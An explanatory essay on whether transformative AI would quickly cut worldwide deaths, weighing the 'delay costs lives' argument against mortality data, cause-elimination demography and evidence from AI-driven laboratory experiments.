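# Would Transformative AI Quickly Reduce Deaths Worldwide?

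## The claim that delaying AI costs lives

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work, including scientific research, at least as well as leading human experts. A system that could run a cancer research programme from the first hypothesis to the final paper, and do equally good work in chemistry, law and engineering, would count, but a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins would not. Several companies are trying to build transformative AI, and many people want them to go more slowly, mostly because they fear it would escape human control. A common reply is that delaying AI would also delay medical advances that could save lives. About 62 million people die each year, or some 170,000 a day. If transformative AI would soon prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would result in tens of millions of deaths that could have been prevented.

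Slowing AI development has become a practical proposal, and anyone who imposes a slowdown will have to answer the charge that delay kills people. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that some AI executives and researchers want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, because they doubt they can safely slow the race on their own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once a person has taken in the stakes.

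### The argument at full strength

The death toll is the least controversial part of the claim. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2025), a table of United Nations estimates and projections, lists 62.4 million deaths for 2024 and 63.6 million for 2026, or about 174,000 a day. Annual deaths are projected to rise as the world's population ages, to roughly 80 million in 2040 and 92 million in 2050. On this reckoning, a year of delay would mean more deaths the later it came.

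The next step in the argument is that AI would greatly increase the supply of scientists. The journalist Kelsey Piper made this case in *The costs of caution* (2023), an essay for Planned Obsolescence, a blog she wrote with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Tens of thousands of people do top-level biomedical research today. Training an advanced AI system takes an enormous amount of computing hardware, which can then run a great many copies of the finished system at once. Piper therefore expects hundreds of millions of AI researchers, each well above human level, or more than a thousand times the present research effort. Other AI systems would meanwhile improve those researchers and the chips they run on. She reasons that someone who thought human scientists might cure cancer in 2200 should see a good chance of a cure within years of the arrival of AI that can do their work. Dario Amodei, who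 runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X in August 2026 that curing most human disease would become possible in roughly five to ten years.

The last step in the argument is that if advanced AI arrives later, so do its cures, and the people they would have saved in the meantime die. The deaths, or years of life, lost this way are called the delay cost. If a treatment would prevent a million deaths a year and it arrives one year late, the delay cost is a million deaths. On the most generous assumptions, the delay cost of one year of AI progress is every death that occurs in a year, and the delay cost of a single month is more than five million deaths.

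Deaths are a rough unit because preventing a death only postpones it, and some people gain much more time than others. A life-year is one year lived by one person, so a treatment that gives five people ten more years each yields 50 life-years. Saving a small child and saving a 90-year-old both count as one death averted, but the child will usually gain many more life-years, unless medicine has also learned to slow or reverse aging.

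### Who argues this, and what they conclude

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in an October 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that such preventable deaths are a form of murder (Fortune, 2023). Supporters of faster AI development also talk of an "invisible graveyard", a phrase that Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology raised in April 2026 to dispute it. His guest in *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), the physician Emilia Javorsky, argued that the promise of a cure is false and that companies use it to justify a dangerous race.

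Piper accepted that delaying AI could lead to deaths it might have prevented, but she still wanted to slow down. Her essay answered a Twitter message from Josh Cason, who had asked supporters of an AI moratorium to think of people with terminal illnesses who could not wait. By her count about 150,000 people die each day, a little below the current figure, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. Her own grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought that hastening advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. But she judged the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe too high. Her judgment assumed little progress on making advanced AI safe, and she was hopeful about what researchers could do with much more time. She also rebuked people on her own side who ask why anyone would risk the world for "trivial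 toys". A reader who had thought about the question as their wife was dying agreed that caution was the better choice on balance.

Matthew Barnett, who favours accelerating AI, starts from much the same estimate of the benefits as Piper but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that nearly every scenario in which AI wipes out humanity involves an extraordinarily capable AI, and that a system that capable could do as much good as harm. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, which he thinks would be clearly worthwhile. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because "nearly a billion people" would die whom faster medicine might have saved. That figure is high, since UN projections for 2027 to 2036 add up to about 700 million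 deaths from every cause. He disagrees with Piper mainly about matters other than medicine. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, and he doubts that delay would make it much safer, since aircraft, cars and anaesthesia became safe through wide use and repair rather than through pauses.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the argument its most formal treatment in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He likens building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to bypass surgery rather than Russian roulette, with humanity as a patient who already has severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient faces a small risk of death each day, and the risks accumulate. Surgery carries a much larger risk of death during the operation, but success brings many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die first.

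His comparison uses two measures. The mortality hazard is the probability that a person dies within a year, at a given age or averaged over a population. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute, gives a world death rate of 7.7 per thousand, so a randomly chosen person has about a 0.77% chance of dying within a year. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) explains that a country with an older population will have a higher rate even if the risk of dying at each age is the same as elsewhere. Life expectancy is the average number of years people would live, or have left to live, at given death rates. INED's figures put it at 73.8 years worldwide for a child born today.

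If the hazard stayed the same at every age, life expectancy would be one divided by the hazard. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a hazard of about 0.07% a year, which would give them a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Nobody can expect to live that long now because real hazards rise steeply with age. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would hold everyone at the hazard of a healthy 20-year-old, so that people could expect 1,400 more years instead of about 40. Because the gain is so large, in his simplest calculation launching immediately is better than never launching unless the chance that it would kill everyone exceeds 97%.

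Bostrom's conclusions are more complicated than that figure suggests. He often finds it best to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause briefly before full deployment. He counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. In a reply under the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he appears to have written that he would not endorse this restriction all things considered.

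### What the single figure assumes

Piper, Barnett and Bostrom differ about risk and about whose interests count. All three start from a large medical benefit, and to get from there to "a year of delay costs 62 million lives" a reader has to accept six separate claims:

1. Transformative AI can find the cures.
2. The cures work in people as well as in cells, animals and simulations.
3. Researchers test them quickly and regulators approve them quickly.
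4. They reach most of the world.
5. Deaths then fall close to zero.
6. Nothing else would have brought about the same fall in deaths.

Piper's thousandfold increase in effort would mainly help discovery. One reader of her essay objected that a shortage of researchers is often not what holds medicine back. Scientists designed the covid vaccine very quickly, the reader argued, and human trials, manufacture and distribution took most of the remaining time. Adding scientists would also not, by itself, make experiments on mice better at predicting how human patients will respond.

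Human trials of a new drug normally have three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small group, often of healthy volunteers, to look for a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to patients with the disease to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or the best existing treatment in a much larger group. This last phase provides most of the evidence regulators use to decide whether to approve the drug.

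Another reader thought AI could avoid much of this. It might learn to verify drugs so reliably that regulators would ask for fewer trials, or that patients would buy the drugs earlier in countries where the law allowed it. Millions of AI workers could plan factories and supply lines and direct the people in them. Even with several years of trials, the gain would be huge if AI arrived in 2035 and brought a cure for cancer in 2040 instead of 2200. Bostrom is more cautious. He does not expect near-AGI systems (those just short of artificial general intelligence, or AI of broadly human ability) to bring a quick, large fall in deaths just before full deployment, because new treatments need extensive trials and then more time to reach global scale. But in his basic model, the mortality hazard drops as soon as a launch succeeds. He would need to explain why trials and scale would stop mattering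 on that date.

A third reader of Piper's essay pointed out that many of the worst diseases already have cures, yet people still die of them because they cannot pay. New cures could fail to reach people for the same reason. Barnett's position depends on an answer to this, since he believes that medical progress requires growth across the whole economy. He wrote in March 2026 that spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they needed, among other things, large plants to liquefy helium. For the same reason, he predicts that better medical AI alone would not cure cancer or reverse aging. He puts his hope in general-purpose AI agents that can replace human workers across many jobs, including those that make and distribute treatments. This view is coherent, but it means that the fall in deaths would have to wait for a much larger change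 than the discovery of new drugs.

Even in Bostrom's scenario, almost six million people would die each year, based on an annual hazard of 0.07% and a population of 8.3 billion. Most would die from accidents and other external causes if the pattern among today's young adults held. Bostrom considers the 0.07% assumption conservative because superintelligence might reduce those deaths too. The scenario also assumes that medicine has defeated aging. Many more people would die in a world that had cured a long list of diseases but not aging.

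The claim that nothing else would have saved the same people gets the least attention. According to UN figures, the world death rate fell from 19.4 per thousand in 1950 to 7.6 in 2023 without any transformative AI. Ordinary medicine will presumably save some of the people whose survival the argument credits to AI, and specialised AI may save more. Fortune replied to Andreessen by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. Several of Piper's readers similarly argued that a pause on the most powerful general systems could leave medical tools alone. Barnett answers that the general systems are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, and that the specialised tools will do much less for health. Bostrom allows that a breakthrough against aging from some other source could make the best launch date considerably later.

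Each of these claims can be partly true, in which case a delay would lead to fewer deaths than the argument implies. For illustration, if AI found treatments for the causes of 80% of deaths, 80% of those treatments worked in people, and they reached 80% of the patients who needed them, the estimated deaths from a one-year delay would fall from 63.6 million to about 33 million. If each share were 50%, the estimate would fall to about 8 million, which is fewer than cancer kills each year but still an enormous number of people.

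If trials and delivery take ten years regardless, a one-year delay in AI still postpones the eventual fall in deaths by one year, and the loss of life may be as large as it would be without the ten-year wait. But the people affected would be those who would have died a decade later, and other medicine could save some of them in the meantime. The patients in Cason's message have only months to live, so the treatments would come too late for them with or without a moratorium.

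## What the world dies of and how much cures could change it

Medicine prevents a death by treating whatever would have caused it, so the value of new cures depends on what people die of and at what age.

### Deaths by cause and age

The UN's population tables put deaths in 2023 at 61.7 million, and *The top 10 causes of death* (2026), a World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet, gives 61 million. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), a worldwide research project led from the University of Washington, estimates 60.0 million, with an uncertainty range of 59.0 to 61.2 million. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) divides the GBD total by cause.

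The causes of death are less certain than the total number of deaths. In many poor countries, doctors don't certify most deaths, so researchers interview relatives about the symptoms, reassign vague diagnoses and use statistical models to fill the gaps. The GBD estimate for tuberculosis is about 1.0 million deaths, with a range of 0.8 million to 1.2 million.

| Cause | Deaths in 2023 (millions) | Share of all deaths |
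|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, stroke and other cardiovascular disease | 19.2 | 32% |
| Cancer | 10.4 | 17% |
| Infections, childbirth, newborn conditions and malnutrition | 10.3 | 17% |
| Injuries | 4 to 5 | 7 to 8% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.6 | 6% |
| Dementia | 2.1 | 3% |
| Diabetes | 2.0 | 3% |
| Everything else, including kidney and liver disease | about 8 | 13% |

The cardiovascular total comes from Scimex's *Heart-related diseases caused 1-in-3 deaths globally in 2023*, a summary of GBD findings, and the cancer total comes from a companion GBD paper published in *The Lancet* in 2025. The lung disease, dementia and diabetes figures come from WHO. WHO attributes 9.5 million of the cardiovascular deaths to ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart muscle, and 6.8 million to stroke. Noncommunicable diseases, which are chronic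 conditions such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes, caused 74% of deaths in 2023, up from 58% in 2000, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026).

Child deaths are spread across the categories in the table. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (Schumacher, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 4.67 million children died before the age of five in 2023, and another 872,000 between five and fourteen. *Global, regional, and national levels and trends in under 5, infant, and neonatal mortality* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure of 4.9 million under-five deaths in 2024, almost half of them in the first month of life.

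Infections, childbirth, newborn conditions and malnutrition cause 17% of deaths but 31% of the life-years lost, because they tend to kill people at younger ages. For each death, the GBD collaborators count the years a person of that age could still have expected to live at the lowest death rates found in any country. The average loss is about 54 years for a death from one of these causes and about 25 years for a death from any other cause.

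Death certificates rarely give old age as the cause, so the share of deaths tied to it depends on the definition. The economist Kevin Kuruc and the philosopher David Manley argue that biological aging causes most deaths even in the least developed regions, because age is by far the largest risk factor for nearly all heart disease, cancer and dementia, and a major one for pneumonia and accidents. In *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, they add that most people who die are over 70. Their estimate that this age group makes up 12% of the population must be too high, since INED puts everyone aged 65 or over at 10.6%, but the error doesn't affect their claim about deaths. A broader definition that counts every death from a noncommunicable disease would raise the share of deaths to about three-quarters, though it includes leukaemia in children and heart attacks at 45. A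 fair range is half to three-quarters, or 30 to 45 million deaths a year.

That share will grow. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to occur at age 80 or over by the late 2050s, compared with 17% in 1995. Annual deaths will also grow, from 67.8 million in 2030 to 73.7 million in 2035 and 86.1 million in 2045, according to UN projections that Statistics Times reproduces. The projections total about 730 million deaths in the 2030s and 850 million in the 2040s.

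Health can improve even as the number of deaths rises. Between 2000 and 2023, annual deaths rose by 18%, but the age-standardised death rate, which adjusts for population ageing, fell by about 30%. The projections for the 2030s and 2040s already assume that this ordinary progress will continue.

### Why curing one disease adds only a few years

Anyone who survives one disease will eventually die of something else. A 75-year-old cured of cancer still has 75-year-old arteries, lungs and kidneys. Demographers call this the Taeuber paradox, after Conrad Taeuber of the US Census Bureau, who pointed out that people cured of cancer could then die of heart disease.

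To measure the effect of curing a disease, demographers remove that cause of death from a life table, which lists the chance of dying at each age, and recalculate life expectancy. Robert Anderson did this for the US National Center for Health Statistics in *United States Life Tables Eliminating Certain Causes of Death* (1999), using American deaths from 1989 to 1991. Eliminating cancer added a little over three years to life expectancy, while eliminating heart disease, stroke and the other major cardiovascular diseases added almost seven.

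The three-year gain from curing cancer is an average over everyone, including the large majority who would never have died of it. At those death rates, a newborn had about a 22% chance of eventually dying of cancer. A cure would add around 15 years to the lives of the people who would have died of it and nothing to anyone else's.

Curing several major diseases together would add more to life expectancy than the sum of the gains from curing each alone, because a person saved from cancer would no longer be at risk of dying from a heart attack instead. S. Jay Olshansky, Bruce Carnes and Christine Cassel estimated in *In Search of Methuselah* (1990) that eliminating all circulatory disease, cancer and diabetes would add about 15 years to American life expectancy, well above that sum.

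These calculations assume that people saved from one disease are otherwise as healthy as anyone else their age, but often they are less healthy. A smoker cured of lung cancer still has a higher risk of heart disease, and a frail patient who survives a stroke may have little resistance to pneumonia. The true gains from curing a single disease are therefore probably somewhat smaller than the published estimates.

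Rich countries have already seen something like this replacement of one cause of death by another. By WHO's count, deaths there from ischaemic heart disease fell by 18% between 2000 and 2023 and deaths from stroke fell by 26%, while deaths from dementia nearly quadrupled, making it the third leading cause. Some of the rise in dementia must come from doctors recording it more often, and much of it comes from growth in the number of very old people, many of whom are alive because they did not die of heart disease at 65.

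### Adult death rates double about every eight years

Cures for single diseases add so few years because the risk of dying rises very steeply with age. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz observed that adult death rates grow by a constant proportion with each year of life. In modern populations they double about every eight years:

death rate at age x = death rate at age 30 × 2^((x − 30) ÷ 8)

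If 6% of 80-year-olds die within a year, which is close to the figure in rich countries, the law gives annual death rates of 3% at age 72, 1.5% at 64 and just under 0.1% at 32. It works well from about 30 to 90. It does not describe deaths among infants or young men's deaths in car crashes, and researchers disagree about whether the rise in death rates slows down among people over 100.

If medicine halved the death rate at every adult age, it would be an enormous achievement, equivalent to curing half of everything. But since the rate doubles every eight years, halving it would only give each person the risk that people eight years younger had before. A 72-year-old, for example, would have the old risk of a 64-year-old. With the death rates above, a 30-year-old could expect 56 more years instead of 48, a gain of just under eight. A 70-year-old would gain between five and six, because some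 of the benefit falls in years they have already lived through.

Each further halving of death rates adds about the same number of years. Cutting them by three-quarters would add between 15 and 16 years for a 30-year-old, and cutting them by nine-tenths would add 26, for an average age at death of about 104. If death rates instead rose more slowly with age, doubling every 16 years after 30 rather than every eight, the same 30-year-old would live to about 111 on average, with no other improvement. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years requires death rates to stop rising with age.

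The law also gives a quick way to check the published cause-elimination estimates. If a disease accounts for the same share of deaths at every adult age, curing it adds roughly this many years:

years gained = 8 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − share))

Using the shares of deaths in Anderson's tables, this formula gives a gain of 2.9 years for cancer (22% of deaths) and 7.3 years for cardiovascular disease (47%). Both are close to Anderson's own results, although the full calculation gives a slightly larger gain for cancer because it tends to kill people earlier. With today's worldwide shares, 17% for cancer and 32% for cardiovascular disease, the gains are about two years and four and a half years. The world figures are rougher because some poor countries have quite different patterns of death, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of several to change the conclusion.

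### Deaths fall after a cure and then climb back

If a perfect cure for cardiovascular disease reached everyone tomorrow, deaths over the following year would fall by about 19 million. But the people saved would grow older, their risk of dying of something else would keep doubling, and most of the reduction in annual deaths would disappear within a couple of decades.

Gompertz's law makes it possible to work out how fast. Take a population in which the number of births has been steady for a long time, and a treatment that leaves a fraction k of the old death rate at every adult age. After t years, deaths as a share of what they would otherwise have been are:

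k ÷ (k + (1 − k) × 2^(−t ÷ 8))

When t is zero, this equals k. The second term in the denominator shrinks over time, because more old people have benefited from the treatment for years and survived to ages where the risk is high again. The ratio eventually returns to one, because in a population with steady births, annual deaths must in the end match annual births, however long people live.

| Years after the cure | Death rates halved at every adult age | Cardiovascular disease cured |
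|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 68 |
| 8 | 67 | 81 |
| 16 | 80 | 89 |
| 24 | 89 | 94 |
| 40 | 97 | 99 |

*Deaths per 100 that would have occurred without the cure.*

So if annual deaths would otherwise have stayed at 60 million, a cure that prevents 19 million deaths in its first year would reduce the annual toll by only about 11 million after eight years and by 3 million after 24. The calculation gives a total of about 230 million deaths prevented over the 24 years, about half of what multiplying the first year's saving by 24 would give (460 million).

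In the real world, the rebound in deaths would stop short of the old level for several decades, perhaps by almost a tenth if death rates were halved. Births rose from 92 million in 1950 to 143 million in 1990, so the people reaching any given old age come from a smaller generation than those a few years behind them. When a cure lets people die later, those who die in any one year were born earlier, when there were fewer births. Total deaths would still rise, because the UN projects that they will rise anyway.

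Giving people eight more years of life is worthwhile even if deaths later rebound. The rebound is much slower when the people saved are young, because a child who survives measles will probably live another 60 or 70 years.

### Which deaths each kind of progress could prevent

Some of the 61 million annual deaths could be prevented without new science. In *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* (2018), Margaret Kruk and colleagues compared 137 low- and middle-income countries with 23 rich ones that have strong health systems. They found 15.6 million excess deaths from 61 conditions in 2016. Medical care as good as that in the rich countries would have prevented 8.6 million of these deaths, and public health measures such as tobacco control and safer roads would have prevented the other 7.0 million.

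A cruder check gives a similar order of magnitude. About 132 million babies are born each year. If roughly five in a thousand died before the age of five, as in rich countries, annual under-five deaths would fall from 4.9 million to about 0.7 million, a drop of 4.2 million. Tuberculosis and HIV, for which effective drugs have existed for decades, kill another 1.8 million people a year. Together that makes about six million avoidable deaths, with a little double counting of children who die of tuberculosis or HIV, and it excludes deaths among adults with untreated high blood pressure. The Lancet Commission on Investing in Health likewise concluded that targeted health spending could cut the chance of dying before 70 by as much as half by mid-century, a goal that the GBD collaborators cite.

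Existing medicine could therefore prevent an estimated total of about nine million deaths a year, or up to 16 million with known public health measures included. This estimate leaves out preventable deaths in rich countries, which would add a little. It may also be slightly out of date, as child deaths have fallen since 2016. Existing treatments fail to reach these people mostly because of shortages of money and staff and problems with distribution.

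Scimex reports a figure that looks much larger, with modifiable risks accounting for almost 80% of the worldwide burden of cardiovascular disease. That burden includes years of disability as well as years lost to death, and the risks include obesity and high blood sugar, which doctors and governments have found very hard to reverse on a large scale. The figure therefore doesn't mean that today's medicine could prevent 15 million deaths.

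A new treatment for a specific disease would postpone some of the remaining disease deaths for a long time, such as that of a 55-year-old woman with pancreatic cancer. It would postpone others only briefly, such as that of an 88-year-old man with heart failure, weak kidneys and early dementia. At the death rates used above, an 85-year-old has about six and a half years left, and removing a third of all causes of death would add only two more. Gaining much more than that would require slowing aging.

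No sharp line separates the patients who need slower aging from the rest, so the size of that group depends on the age cutoff. With a cutoff of 70, it is about 31 million, since slightly more than half of all deaths occur above that age. With a cutoff of 80, it is closer to 19 million, assuming the share of deaths at 80 and over has risen steadily from its 1995 level towards the UN projection for the 2050s. That is fewer than the 30 to 45 million deaths tied to old age in general, because specific treatments could still do a lot for people whose age contributed to their disease but who are otherwise in fair health.

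| What would prevent the death for a substantial time | Deaths a year (millions) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Existing medicine and known public health measures | 12 | 9 to 16 |
| New treatments for specific diseases | 20 | 10 to 30 |
| Slower aging | 25 | 19 to 31 |

The other four million or so deaths are mainly from injuries that neither better care nor known safety measures would prevent. The figure for new treatments is the least certain because it is what remains after subtracting the others, so it includes all their errors. Some people over 80 would also benefit from better use of existing drugs, which makes the categories even less distinct.

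The argument that delay leads to 62 million deaths a year holds only if AI would prevent nearly all of them. An AI that produced excellent drugs for cancer, heart disease and dementia but left aging alone could at most prevent the 20 million deaths in the middle row for a substantial time, along with some of the 12 million above it if the new drugs were cheaper or easier to deliver than the old ones. It would also postpone many of the 25 million deaths in the bottom row by a year or two each. This would sharply reduce deaths in the first years after the cures, but most of the postponed deaths would then occur.

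## How far AI can speed up biomedical discovery

Substantially delaying about 45 million of each year's deaths would require treatments that don't exist yet, either for specific diseases or for aging itself. How soon transformative AI could supply them depends first on how fast it could do biological research. The best-known estimate is in Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which predicts that AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten.

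### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's prediction starts from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields that runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. This is a higher bar than transformative AI, which need only match leading experts. Powerful AI has no body, but it can operate laboratory robots and direct human technicians. Amodei has in mind a virtual biologist that designs and runs experiments and invents new methods of measurement. He stresses this because people often take him to mean software that analyses other people's data.

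Amodei guesses that scientists make about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most of them are tools or techniques. He lists gene editing with CRISPR, DNA sequencing, better microscopes, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a cancer. He thinks most of the rest of biology and medicine follows from discoveries like these.

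Amodei then argues that talent limits such discoveries more than money does. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. Many began as small projects that few people believed in. If talent is the constraint and most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, a vast number of brilliant AI biologists could pursue hundreds of them at once. He concludes that major discoveries would come at least ten times as fast.

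Amodei's conclusion would hold even if major discoveries accounted for only half of progress and AI sped up nothing else. Progress would still be 5.5 times as fast, so ten years would bring 55 years' worth. His assumption that AI would speed up major discoveries tenfold matters much more, and the evidence for it is thin. Scientists who have made one great discovery also get better laboratories and more money, so their later successes may owe as much to resources as to talent. Researchers spent some of the 25 years before CRISPR gene editing on experiments to find out what the system does in bacteria. Amodei presents the tenfold figure as a guess informed by his time as a biologist.

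Amodei expects a compressed century to bring reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths. He supports the cancer forecast by noting that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100 years, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years. Part of the past decline also came from people smoking less, which faster laboratory work can't repeat. So even if Amodei is right about the speed of research, his cancer forecast requires each year's worth of progress to reduce deaths by more than it has in the past.

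Amodei also lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve:

- **The speed of the physical world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
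- **Physical laws.** No amount of cleverness can get round them.

He compares the situation to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. He thinks AI would find ways around many of the limits over time, for instance by inventing cell experiments to replace those on live animals.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, partly because scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. A project that needs ten successive mouse experiments of four months each will take more than three years, no matter how many copies of an AI work on it. But those copies could run thousands of such projects side by side, so he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. Some readers think he is still too cautious, because systems far beyond human ability might find ways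 around delays that look unavoidable today.

### Slow experiments and missing data

Niko McCarty, who writes about biology for Asimov Press, replied soon afterwards in *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024). He accepts most of Amodei's list of obstacles but thinks Amodei passes too quickly over the tools scientists would need to overcome them.

Cloning a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a step in nearly all molecular biology, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades. Experiments also need expensive materials. The price of synthetic DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to $0.10 by 2020 and has not fallen since. At that price, the DNA for a protein of 1,000 amino acids costs about $300, and a scientist may want to test thousands of proteins.

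Experiments also go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the AI startup FutureHouse and whose laboratory spent six months investigating a failing project. The cause was a chemical leaching out of a rubber gasket. To catch a fault like that, a robot would have to notice an unexpected oily film on a dish.

Biologists still understand cells poorly. They don't know what hundreds of genes do in *E. coli*, the microbe they have studied most. When researchers deleted an important gene, Akt1, in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal. McCarty argues that AI won't be able to predict such results until biologists have much better measurements of how cells change over time.

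The AI newsletter Transformer similarly argues that AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that Amodei cites as a proof of principle, had unusual advantages. Structural biologists had spent about 50 years working out the shapes of proteins and had put the results in a large, clean database. The program's task was well defined, and scientists already knew how to check its answers. Cancer, which is more than 200 diseases, has no such database. A biopsy captures some of a tumour's cells at one moment, and measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cell become resistant to a drug.

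Amodei would answer that a virtual biologist could collect the missing data. This is a good reply to the claim that AI can only analyse existing measurements, but it makes progress depend on how many experiments laboratories can run and how long each takes. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told the newsletter Transformer that robots still struggle with biology research because nobody can build anything as capable as the human hand. The newsletter expects robots that can handle wriggling mouse pups to take years, if not decades. In the meantime, an AI could direct human technicians, but only as many as laboratories could train and house.

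Javorsky, the physician who disputes the promise of an AI cancer cure, doubts that a lack of intelligence holds medicine back. She told the Center for Humane Technology that the world already has more scientists than its labs and research budgets can support. She said that, by some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now doubles in 73 days, yet the number of new treatments approved has stayed flat.

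The 73-day figure presumably reflects growth in papers and data more than in understanding. Approvals are better evidence, and because they have stayed flat, they suggest that adding researchers brings diminishing returns. If so, Piper's thousandfold increase in research effort would not produce a proportional increase in cures. Flat approvals are weaker evidence against Amodei, whose argument depends on researchers being far more talented than today's as well as more numerous. But if lab space is scarce, even these researchers will have to wait for it.

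Javorsky would rather spend money on scarce resources. She contrasts the $540 billion or more that companies will invest in building advanced AI in 2026 with the $7.2 billion budget of the US National Cancer Institute. The comparison shows that building many more laboratories might cost little by the AI industry's standards, though investors who lost interest in AI would not necessarily fund cancer research instead.

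### What AI has done in the laboratory

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with a robotic laboratory in Boston, have tested how far an AI can run experiments on its own. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected the laboratory to GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025. They asked the model to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract of broken-open bacteria instead of in living cells. The recipe has many ingredients, and changing one can alter the effect of another.

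GPT-5 designed each batch of recipes, and software checked that the robots could carry them out. The robots mixed the ingredients in plates with 384 small wells, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how much of a glowing test protein each well contained. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch. Over six months, GPT-5 went through six rounds and about 29,500 recipes, and the project as a whole tested about 36,000. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with the previous record of $698, and gave a 27% higher yield.

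The gains did not come from GPT-5 alone. Halfway through, the researchers gave it internet access, data-analysis software and a paper describing the previous record. They also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. Performance then jumped, but the results don't show which change mattered most. OpenAI says GPT-5 took three rounds to set the new record after getting the new tools. People wrote the instructions for the robots, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. When the team tried one of the leading recipes on 12 other proteins, only six appeared in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory stain.

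The experiment's timing is the most useful part for judging Amodei's thesis. Its 29,500 incubations of 20 hours each would have taken 67 years one after another, so running them in parallel saved decades. If the laboratory had been able to incubate every plate in a round at once, the six rounds of reactions would have taken five days, or about 3% of the six months. Preparation, design, robot time and repairs would account for the rest, and better AI with more robots could shorten all of those. But if each round had been a three-month experiment on mice, six rounds would have taken at least 18 months.

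Other AI systems focus on choosing what to test. Google's Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. AACR's *Eye on AI* (2026), a cancer research association's review of such systems, reports that 30 experts assessed its proposals and that three of the five drugs tested in the laboratory acted against the cancer. Experts selected the hypotheses to test, so they share credit with the AI for the three successes. FutureHouse's Robin goes further, with two agents that search the scientific literature and a third that interprets laboratory results and proposes follow-up experiments, according to Clinical Laboratory International.

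At Stanford, a team of AI agents called the Virtual Lab designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody-like molecules) against covid variants. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026) reports that two bound well to both the newer variants and the original virus. Biomni, another Stanford system, mainly analyzes data. In an example from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, a researcher gave it 458 spreadsheets of glucose-monitor data from 30 people and asked an open-ended question about body heat. Biomni used spikes in glucose to infer when people had eaten, then compared their temperatures before and after meals. It still can't do most physical experiments, and epocrates, a medical reference service, warns that its output can be plausible but wrong.

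Results from autumn 2026 show AI taking on more of the research process. In September, Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, described a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that, with little human help, forms hypotheses about brewer's yeast, designs experiments for a robot named Eve and interprets the results. In October, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* reported a project with the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research in which AI agents searched data from millions of brain cells for clues worth following up. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models had designed proteins and that laboratory tests found evidence that these proteins bound to five targets.

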